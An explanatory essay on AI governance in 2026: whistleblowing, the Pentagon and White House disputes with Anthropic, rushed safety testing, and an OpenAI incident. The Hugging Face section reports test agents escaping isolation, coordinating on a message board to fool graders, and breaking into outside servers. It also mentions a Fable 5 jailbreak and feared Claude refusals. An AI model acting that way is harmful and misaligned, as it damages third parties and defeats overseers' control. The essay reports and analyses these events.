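The most practical objection, raised by company leaders, is about leaks. Supporters reply that a tester can usually say that the company skipped a test without publishing the method. But sometimes the dangerous detail is the only convincing evidence, which gives her a good reason to take it privately to a regulator or an independent expert.

A related problem with letting staff publish once "other processes have failed" is that someone has to decide when they have failed. If the company decides, it can always say that it is still looking into the matter, but if the employee decides, anyone who dislikes the outcome of a complaint can claim the right to publish. An independent body could settle the question, so the case for protecting publication is much stronger where such a body exists.

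A second objection is that the public gets a selective account. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the people behind the 2024 letter called OpenAI reckless without offering many details. The signatories could reply that confidentiality agreements, which they were also protesting, limited what they could say, since OpenAI had lifted only its ban on criticism. But readers still had to take the accusation largely on trust. The company may also be unable to correct a partial account without revealing its own secrets. An investigator who can see the documents and question both sides is better placed to judge than the readers of an open letter.

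Critics also say insiders present disagreement as wrongdoing, and Coxon's case gives them some support. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly", but he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He was mainly worried about what it might do later, as the pressure to win increased. Someone who saw only his posts could easily have thought he was reporting misconduct.

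Supporters reply that a warning can be valuable even if nobody has done anything wrong, as when an engineer says that a bridge will not carry next year's traffic. This is a good reason to let people like Coxon speak, but the public still has to decide how much weight to give a prediction from someone who has seen only part of the company's work.

Some sceptics go further and treat dire warnings as advertising, because such warnings make a company's products seem extraordinarily powerful. Coxon denied that his posts were a marketing stunt and pointed out that he had left before any of his equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. That makes a financial motive unlikely, but it isn't evidence that his forecast is accurate.

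Unlike Coxon, the tester who saw a colleague skip a required step has a specific fact that an investigator could confirm from the company's records, and she still has a job and shares to lose. She needs protection more than he did, and a regulator could do more with what she knows.

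## The case for government authority over releases, and the two disputes that tested it in 2026

A regulator who learns that a company skipped a safety test can do little about the launch unless the law lets someone in government delay it. Officials who want that power argue that releasing a highly capable model affects the whole country, so the company should not make the final decision.

In 2026 the US government twice used penalties to try to override Anthropic's decisions about its models. In February the Pentagon wanted the company to lift limits on how the military could use Claude. In June the White House wanted Anthropic to withdraw a model the company had launched three days earlier.

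### Why officials want the last word

Governments know about some threats that companies don't. For example, an intelligence agency may have learned that a foreign group is preparing to attack a power grid and lacks one skill that a new model would supply. If the agency has to keep this secret, the company's testers can't take it into account.

A company may also see a danger but give it too little weight, because it collects the revenue from a release while most of the damage from a cyberattack falls on others. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed to list its shares in June, before that month's dispute, and that a recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion. This doesn't show that money affected anyone's judgement, but it is the kind of incentive that worries officials.

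Elected governments, unlike chief executives, also answer to voters for national security. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote in February that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". This argument is strongest on military questions. It is weaker when officials keep their reasons for an order secret, because voters then can't judge the order.

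AI companies have helped the officials' case by warning how dangerous their products could be. Anthropic at first described its Mythos model as too dangerous to release broadly. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said that if you "describe your product as a munition in every press release", a government will eventually believe you. A think tank aligned with President Trump later used Anthropic's warnings in a court brief supporting the Pentagon, according to *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026).

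Anthropic agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic and the government therefore disagree more about how the government used this power than about whether it should have it.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

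American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave other customers, such as by allowing offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or switch it off, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). With the limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

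That autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He thought that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated how much AI could do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Michael objected to terms that would constrain the military beyond what the law required.

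Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February 2026. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms.

Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused, which would restrict the use of its products in government work on security grounds. He would also cut it off from other agencies and the Pentagon's partners. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the designation treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while using the Act treated it as essential.

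Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the supply-chain designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

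Michael wrote the formal justification, a four-page risk assessment dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced the result. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

By then, agencies including the Treasury and the State Department had started to drop Claude. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation, and the company estimated that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

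### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. The California suit challenged his use of a defence procurement statute, along with Trump's order and the ban on contractors. The other asked the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit to review the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

The government mainly feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Michael also said there were signs that the company wanted a say in operations. He said its leaders had told the Pentagon in December to call them for permission if it ever needed an exception to the limits, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

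On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and the Fifth by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the procurement statute did not cover Anthropic, because Congress had written that law to deal with an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert military systems.

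By then, the government's technical argument had largely failed, because undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it. The government then said its real concern was that the company might secretly tamper with a future version. Testing can miss hidden behaviour in any AI model, but the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals, and the only difference it could cite was its own distrust of Anthropic.

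The Pentagon had also skipped some of its own safeguards. Its rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract. He said a reorganisation had given his office this job, but Lin replied that nobody had changed the rule.

Government lawyers also retreated from Hegseth's ban on contractors, telling the court that these companies could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Lin found that Hegseth had no authority to order the ban. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

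The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

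Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered authorised. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions but thought them irrelevant, because the 2018 act depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 act, like the procurement statute, required malicious intent.

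Much of the difference between the rulings comes from the different laws the courts applied. The D.C. Circuit did not dispute Lin's view that the procurement statute requires a bad motive. It also asked only whether Hegseth's decision under the 2018 act was reasonable, and it resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour.

But the judges also drew different conclusions from what appear to be the same events. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists two pieces of evidence that persuaded the majority: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would violate its terms of use.

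Lin gives a much less alarming account of the refusals. Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation that the executive had questioned.

The courts also disagreed about whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Lin thought it had, but the D.C. Circuit rejected that claim. Lin's finding had more to support it because her case covered Trump's order and the ban on contractors, which went well beyond deciding what the Pentagon buys.

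The designation under the 2018 act stands for now, and contractors must keep Claude out of covered Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Other federal agencies may use Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority's reading of the law "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

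On 18 November, the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

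If the majority's reading survives, a company's honest safety restriction can count as a supply-chain risk. For example, an engineer might report that a model is too unreliable for a military task, and her employer might then forbid that use in its contracts. The company could lose its defence business as a result, which would give managers a reason to wish she had not written down her finding.

### Rival companies' staff take Anthropic's side

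Employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit on 13 March. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology and how others might misuse it.

Within hours of the break between the Pentagon and Anthropic, OpenAI had announced a deal to supply the Pentagon with AI. Its employees supported a competitor in a dispute their employer stood to gain from, so they were unlikely to be simply protecting their company. Lin cited the brief from the 38 employees as evidence that the punishment would discourage others from speaking.

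These employees were defending a company's right to set limits on its own products. The ruling would give little direct help to a worker at that company who disagrees with the limits or thinks they are too weak.

### Fable 5's first week

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards to block access to its most dangerous cyber skills. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed and went to a limited group of customers.

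Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned the government about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). Most of what the public knows about the following day comes from unnamed people who spoke to Politico and Axios. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* relays Politico's report, and Demir (2026) relays Axios's. Times in the table are US Eastern.

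| When | What happened | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June | Jassy raises concerns about Fable 5's safeguards after officials ask Amazon for feedback | Unnamed people, via Hindustan Times |
| Within 24 hours | Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others meet to decide on a response | Same report |
| Friday 12 June, about noon | Officials first try to reach Amodei | Unnamed person close to Anthropic, via Hindustan Times |
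| 1 pm | Officials tell Anthropic to take the models down, with a 90-minute deadline | One unnamed source, via Demir |
| About 1:15 pm | Amodei joins the discussions, which include three calls with senior officials | Unnamed person close to Anthropic, via Hindustan Times |
| 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's export control directive reaches Anthropic | Anthropic, on the record |
| Late Friday | Anthropic disables both models for every customer | Anthropic, on the record |

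The two sides give conflicting accounts of that afternoon. A senior White House official told Politico that the government imposed the controls only after "begging them for hours to work with us". A person familiar with Anthropic's position replied that nobody had begged or asked for anything, and that officials had announced the deadline without giving details of the threat. Officials also claimed that Amodei was at first unavailable because he was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic called this "absolutely false".

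The timings are consistent with parts of both accounts. A 90-minute deadline set at 1 pm would have expired at 2:30 pm, but the directive arrived nearly three hours after that. Officials may well have opened with an ultimatum and then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the models itself. That would still be coercive, since Anthropic would have known throughout that refusing would probably bring a penalty.

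Demir's source also claimed that Anthropic had finished testing Fable 5 with the government and received approval to release it. Anthropic's public statement supports only part of this. The company wrote that it had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others to attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, but it did not mention approval.

### An order aimed at foreigners

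An export control directive is a Commerce Department order restricting who may receive a technology. This one barred every foreign national from using the models, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. It was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

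Americans could in theory have kept their access, but Anthropic would have had to determine the nationality of everyone using a product that, by its own account, reached hundreds of millions of people. Many of them used it through other companies' software. Anthropic instead shut the models down for all customers, and Fable 5 stayed unavailable until 1 July.

The directive was particularly awkward for Anthropic's staff. If a US citizen and a colleague on a work visa had tested Fable 5 together, only the citizen could have kept using it, even if the colleague was the person best placed to repair the safeguard that worried the government.

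Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would lead many Chinese-born researchers to leave American companies. No one has shown that this happened. But a foreign employee whose right to stay in the country already depends on her job now has reason to fear that the government could also cut her off from the work.

### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and worked only in specific circumstances, whereas a universal jailbreak would open up a wide range of dangerous skills. The company wrote that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor software weaknesses that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without any bypass. It knew of no case in which the bypass had led to harm.

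It also argued that no company can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that treating one narrow bypass as grounds for withdrawing a model "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

The government thought the problem was much more serious. An unnamed White House official told Politico that officials had reviewed Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency, which believed there was enough evidence of a serious vulnerability. Neither the White House nor the agency published that evidence, and Anthropic said the directive contained no specific details of the concern.

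Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to play down the problem, but it made specific claims under its own name, and outsiders with access to the demonstration could test them. The government's claim came from one unnamed official, but it still deserves some weight because the National Security Agency has expertise and secret intelligence that Anthropic lacks. The agency had also begun using Mythos in April, according to news reports that Lin cited, so its staff may have known the technology well.

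Amazon's involvement makes the warning somewhat more credible, because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and stood to lose money from a shutdown. However, it also makes competing models.

The two sides may also have been answering different questions. Anthropic described what the demonstration had produced, while a security agency would also ask what a skilled attacker might do with the same method. A bypass that looks harmless in a demonstration can still be dangerous when someone else uses it, particularly if the model behind the safeguards is very capable. But that risk is a reason for more testing, and officials would need evidence from those tests to justify a complete withdrawal.

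### When official pressure breaks the Constitution

Officials can violate the First Amendment without issuing a formal order. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent distributors lists of books and magazines it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban anything, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited to ask what they had done about the lists. The Supreme Court ruled that this was unconstitutional censorship because the threats had led distributors to stop selling the publications.

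The court returned to the subject in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's chief financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to go easy on an insurer's violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this would be unconstitutional if true. Officials may criticise people, try to persuade them and enforce the law, but they may not use the threat of official action to punish or suppress views they dislike.

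Judges look at the whole context to decide whether an official made such a threat. They usually consider the official's words and tone, the official's power over the person, whether the person took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

This test is narrower than the everyday idea of coercion. An inspector who threatens to close a restaurant unless the owner gets rid of the rats is coercing the owner, but she isn't punishing anyone's speech. To win under *Vullo*, Anthropic would have to show that officials threatened it and that they did so because of what it had said.

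The Pentagon dispute clearly involved a threat. Hegseth had great power over the company, set a deadline and described the penalties. His ban on contractors also closely resembles the conduct in *Vullo*, because it pressed other businesses to cut off the company he wanted to punish.

The government's motive is harder to establish. The government argued that this was a contract dispute that involved no speech, and that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms in silence. Lin rejected the idea that business dealings fall outside the First Amendment, citing *Vullo*. She then applied a related test for retaliation, which depends on whether protected speech was a substantial reason for the punishment and whether the government would have acted the same way without it.

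She relied partly on timing. Nobody in the government had recorded any concern about Anthropic as a supply-chain risk until the argument became public, and the punishment came one day after Amodei's statement. Trump and Hegseth had also attacked the company's ideology when they announced the punishment, and Michael, in his assessment, had complained about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

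The government's answer is much less convincing as a reason to tell every federal agency, including those with no role in defence, to stop using Claude than it would be if the Pentagon had only changed suppliers. Any customer may leave over terms it dislikes.

Anthropic would have a harder time making a First Amendment claim over Fable 5. If the reports of the deadline are accurate, officials made a threat, but they say they were responding to a security flaw. It is also unsettled whether giving the public access to an AI model counts as speech.

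Some people in the industry saw the directive as further punishment for the February dispute, and two senior officials had publicly attacked the company. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, called the directive "cartoonish" but said he could not tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic or were just extreme about national security. Amazon's reported warning and the government's friendly talks with Anthropic about Mythos in April suggest a real security concern.

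Anthropic could also have argued that it had no fair chance to respond. The Fifth Amendment normally requires the government to hear a company before imposing a lasting penalty, but officials can act first in an emergency. A dangerous flaw in a model already open to the public is much more likely to count as an emergency than a contract negotiation that had gone on for months. Companies also have fewer ways to challenge export controls, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts those controls from most of the ordinary law on reviewing agency decisions.

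Italy has shown that a government can interrupt access to an AI product more openly. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The authority published its legal reasons and then a list of changes it wanted. OpenAI made enough of these changes to restore the service about a month after the order. This dispute was about privacy, which is easier to discuss in public than a method of attack. But the US government could at least have given Anthropic its evidence in private.

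### The missing evidence

Government emails from before 24 February could settle much of the argument over the Pentagon's motives. If officials were already worried that Anthropic might tamper with Claude, the designation would look more like a security decision. If they started discussing the risk only after Amodei criticised them in public, Lin's finding of retaliation would be stronger.

The Pentagon could also test its fear that Claude would refuse authorised work. It has the government version of the model and can give it realistic military tasks that the law and the contract allow. Frequent refusals would support the D.C. Circuit's view that the Pentagon's concern was reasonable. If refusals were rare, only the two limits in the contract would remain in dispute, and the Pentagon could have dealt with those by choosing another supplier. A rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit could clarify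 what the law allows, but it would not establish how often Claude refuses authorised work.

Independent testers could compare Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 in a secure laboratory, using the bypass on Fable 5 and giving both models the same software to examine. If GPT-5.5 found the same weaknesses without a bypass, the result would support Anthropic's account for those tasks. If Fable 5 found serious new weaknesses that GPT-5.5 missed, the government would have had good reason to act quickly.

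The testers would also need to see the National Security Agency's analysis, in secret if necessary, because the agency may have worried about something that Amazon's demonstration did not show. Any changes Anthropic made to the safeguards before 1 July would also be useful evidence. A major repair would suggest that the government had found a real problem, while a return with the same safeguards would be hard to reconcile with the urgency of 12 June.

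Even a serious flaw would not fully explain why the government chose this kind of order. The directive did not bar any American from using Fable 5, although an American criminal could have exploited the same bypass. Officials may have used export controls because they had no law designed for withdrawing a dangerous model. Proposals for stop orders are meant to fill that gap.

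## Has pressure to release shortened safety testing?

People who want stop orders or stronger protection for insiders often argue that AI companies cut their safety tests short to meet launch dates. The evidence is strongest for OpenAI's GPT-4o, because a member of the company's testing team admitted that the schedule had been tight. In most other cases, the evidence comes from unnamed staff. Nobody has shown that a longer test would have changed a decision to release a model.

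### Bard and Bing

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. The next month, Bloomberg reported that employees who tried Bard before the launch had found some of its advice dangerous, including scuba diving tips that one of them thought could kill someone. Another had asked colleagues not to launch it. Bloomberg drew on 18 current and former staff and on internal documents, so this case is better sourced than most.

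According to Bloomberg, Jen Gennai, who led Google's work on AI governance, overruled members of her team who had concluded that Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that she had added risks to the team's list and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch. The two sides disagree about how the reviewers' conclusion was handled, but neither says the review was too short. Staff also said they had been told not to get in the way of new AI products. That instruction is pressure, but it is coercive only if staff faced a penalty for disobeying it.

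Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. He believed this version used an early form of GPT-4, which was not yet public. Microsoft at first denied using OpenAI's technology in the tests. After the article appeared, it confirmed that some of them had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

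Kokotajlo's account was second-hand. Microsoft's reversal confirmed its central point, but not who wanted the tests to go ahead or why. When Microsoft launched the new Bing more widely in February 2023, the chatbot insulted some users and declared its love for a journalist, and the company soon limited the length of conversations. The behaviour was embarrassing rather than catastrophic, but a safety board might have wanted to know about it first.

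### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 was its first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. The Washington Post reported, in an article republished by the Sun Journal, that testers squeezed the framework's evaluations into a single week to meet a date set by the company's leaders, despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

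Three people described this pressure to the Post, all anonymously because they feared retaliation. One said, "We basically failed at the process." Their accounts describe a hard deadline rather than coercion, since none of them is quoted as saying that a manager threatened a tester.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged the launch had been stressful. A representative of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said a week had been enough to finish the tests. But he accepted that the timing had been "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking its approach. His admission is better evidence than the complaints, because he was defending the company. Both sides agree that the team had a week but disagree about whether that was enough.

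The representative also said that he saw in April that time would be short and raised the problem with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. According to him, they agreed that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests found anything alarming. He said that in the weeks before the launch the team did practice runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

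This fallback is the company's best defence, because leaders could have launched on time without releasing an unsafe model if the test results had been bad. It also suggests how firmly they were committed to the date, since the plan allowed them to switch models but not to delay the launch.

The team warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. This may have mattered more than the short test period, because a committee that receives results just before a launch can still spot an obvious danger but has little chance to question a doubtful result and ask for another test.

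The week covered only part of the testing. Outside red teamers had also worked on the model, some for months, and OpenAI held back some audio and visual features for more safety work. The employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass, but they objected that OpenAI had treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought. The Post reported no danger that the tests had missed.

William Saunders, a research engineer who resigned that February, said he had seen a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He left before the GPT-4o tests, so his account concerns earlier products, but it makes the May launch look less like an isolated lapse.

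### From months to days

Held promised that OpenAI would allow more time in future. In April 2025, less than a year later, the Financial Times reported that the company was giving testers only days to examine its most powerful new models, citing eight people familiar with the testing. Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which summarises the report. One current tester called the change "reckless" and said that this was a time for more caution. Some researchers said that OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with making biological weapons.

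The report attributed the hurry to competition with Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI replied that it still put safety first and relied on automated tools and on tests of nearly final models.

Automation makes it difficult to compare testing times with GPT-4's. A program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, so a few days of testing in 2025 might have covered more than several weeks did in 2023. But some work is hard to speed up. A biologist testing whether a model can help with a dangerous experiment needs time to read its answers, notice a promising one and try again.

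Testing a nearly final model saves time at the end, but the company has to show that later changes did not matter. If engineers alter the model after a biologist tests it, her results apply to a version the public never uses. Public accounts don't show how much OpenAI changed its models after these tests, and no one has linked a particular harm to the shorter test periods.

Some critics see releasing a model without a safety report as another sign of haste. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without one, though it had promised governments that it would publish safety reports for major models. Google DeepMind said it had tested the model before release and that a report was coming, but none had appeared a week later, according to Nolan and Kahn (2025) in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. OpenAI had also released Deep Research, a tool for long research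 tasks, weeks before publishing its safety report.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, concluded that companies that couldn't keep these promises were "clearly releasing models too quickly". The evidence doesn't establish this, because a company can finish its tests on time and be slow to write them up. But when a report is late, outsiders can't check the company's claim to have tested the model properly until the public is already using it.

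### The breach of Hugging Face

The most serious case happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, and had tried to cut them off from the internet. Many of the test's tasks may have been impossible. Copies of the models working as agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) got online through flaws in Artifactory, a shared software store that they also used to exchange tips. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

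The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. They also got into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI says none of its customers' data was affected. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) judged the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, and pointed out that the same behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

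OpenAI staff told Wired that pressure to ship products had contributed to the breach. This complaint differs from the one about GPT-4o because the harm came from the testing itself. More testing of the same kind might have made things worse. OpenAI found that the longer an agent worked on a problem, the more likely it was to start probing the system around it and to join the message board.

OpenAI never meant to release the research prototype that did most of the damage, so a launch date for that model can't have been the cause. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part. Commercial pressure could still have contributed indirectly, for instance if engineers were too busy with products to secure the research systems, or if managers wanted interrupted tests resumed quickly.

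OpenAI's published accounts show that the company had several chances to stop the agents earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet without permission | The significance of the board does not reach the leaders who handle the July outage |
| 27 June | A security tool flags suspicious network activity, which responders trace to an ExploitGym run and the message board | On-call staff advise that the run does not need to stop |
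| 4–5 July | The agents' heavy activity knocks out the software store, and responders find that someone has gained administrator control | The company takes the store offline, cancels the agents' credentials and blocks the known weaknesses |
| 7 July | — | Cyber tests resume, and agents are back on the internet the next day |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an automated attacker has broken in | OpenAI gets in touch the next day, as a worried customer |
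| 19–20 July | A security alert leads responders to the agents | OpenAI stops the tests and tells Hugging Face that its models were probably responsible |

The quick restart on 7 July fits the staff account, but it would also make sense if engineers believed they had fixed the problem. The June decision is even harder to interpret, because the people who let the test continue were on-call staff, and OpenAI gives no reason for their advice. They may have felt unable to interrupt important work, or they may have misjudged the danger.

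OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) blames other causes. Training had sometimes rewarded the models for cheating, and the agents rarely gave up on tasks they couldn't solve. The company had tools that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these tools would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also admits that staff did not pass on early warnings effectively. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that the company had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*.

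Pressure to release products is not on that list, but it is not ruled out either. OpenAI's technical report focuses on technical lessons and says that a separate review of how the company responds to such incidents is still under way. The company has a strong interest in technical explanations, because technical faults are easier to fix than haste by executives, and a finding of such haste would be more damaging in court. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the report also leaves out the instructions researchers gave the agents.

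The outside investigation was more independent but narrower in scope. OpenAI invited two researchers from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent six days in OpenAI's offices and received no payment. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did, mostly between 7 and 13 July. They found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly to learn how to fool the program they expected to score their answers.

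This finding challenges OpenAI's emphasis on agents looking for solutions online, but it is not evidence of the mood among the staff. The agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although Wijk and colleagues say that they mark in the text every removal important to their conclusions. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, said that the investigation covered "arguably not even the most important parts" of the affair, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

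The published investigations neither confirm nor refute what staff told Wired. Commercial hurry could explain the missing monitors and lost warnings, but so could overconfidence or disorganisation. A message from someone who asked for monitoring, or for a longer pause in early July, and was told there was no time would be much better evidence. The people who investigated the breach are the most likely to know of such a message, and OpenAI has since dismissed some of them.

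### When companies slowed down

Companies also delay their own work. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It says this was expensive and delayed its research. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, this may have been the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of its cyber abilities.

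Anthropic took similar steps after its models also broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. At the end of August, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI's 11-day halt in September followed another failure of isolation.

These pauses show that executives will accept delays after something has gone wrong. They are weaker evidence of what happens before an accident, when a tester has only a suspicion and the launch date is near. OpenAI also had reasons to slow down that had little to do with its testers. The Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed it over the breach in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents, as Axios reported. A second attack on another company would have been a legal and commercial disaster.

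OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra later in September is better evidence that launch dates don't always take priority over safety findings. OpenAI says it gave up a planned release because of what its safety tests had found. No outsider has published the test results behind that decision, but a company that ignored its testers would have had little reason to announce such an awkward finding about its own product.

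It is much less clear whether staff objections influenced any of this. An unnamed source told Axios that the breach had started a broader change in how AI companies think about building more powerful models safely. Dan Shipper, who runs the media and software company Every, said researchers inside OpenAI were worried because the problem was more widespread than they had first thought. But Shipper doesn't work at OpenAI, and the researchers' worry doesn't show that they persuaded anyone to stop.

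More than 300 OpenAI employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement in late July, shortly before the first pause. The timing suggests a possible link, but the employees asked for international tools to slow AI development, not for a delay to Astra. OpenAI attributes its measures to the breach and to Astra's abilities.

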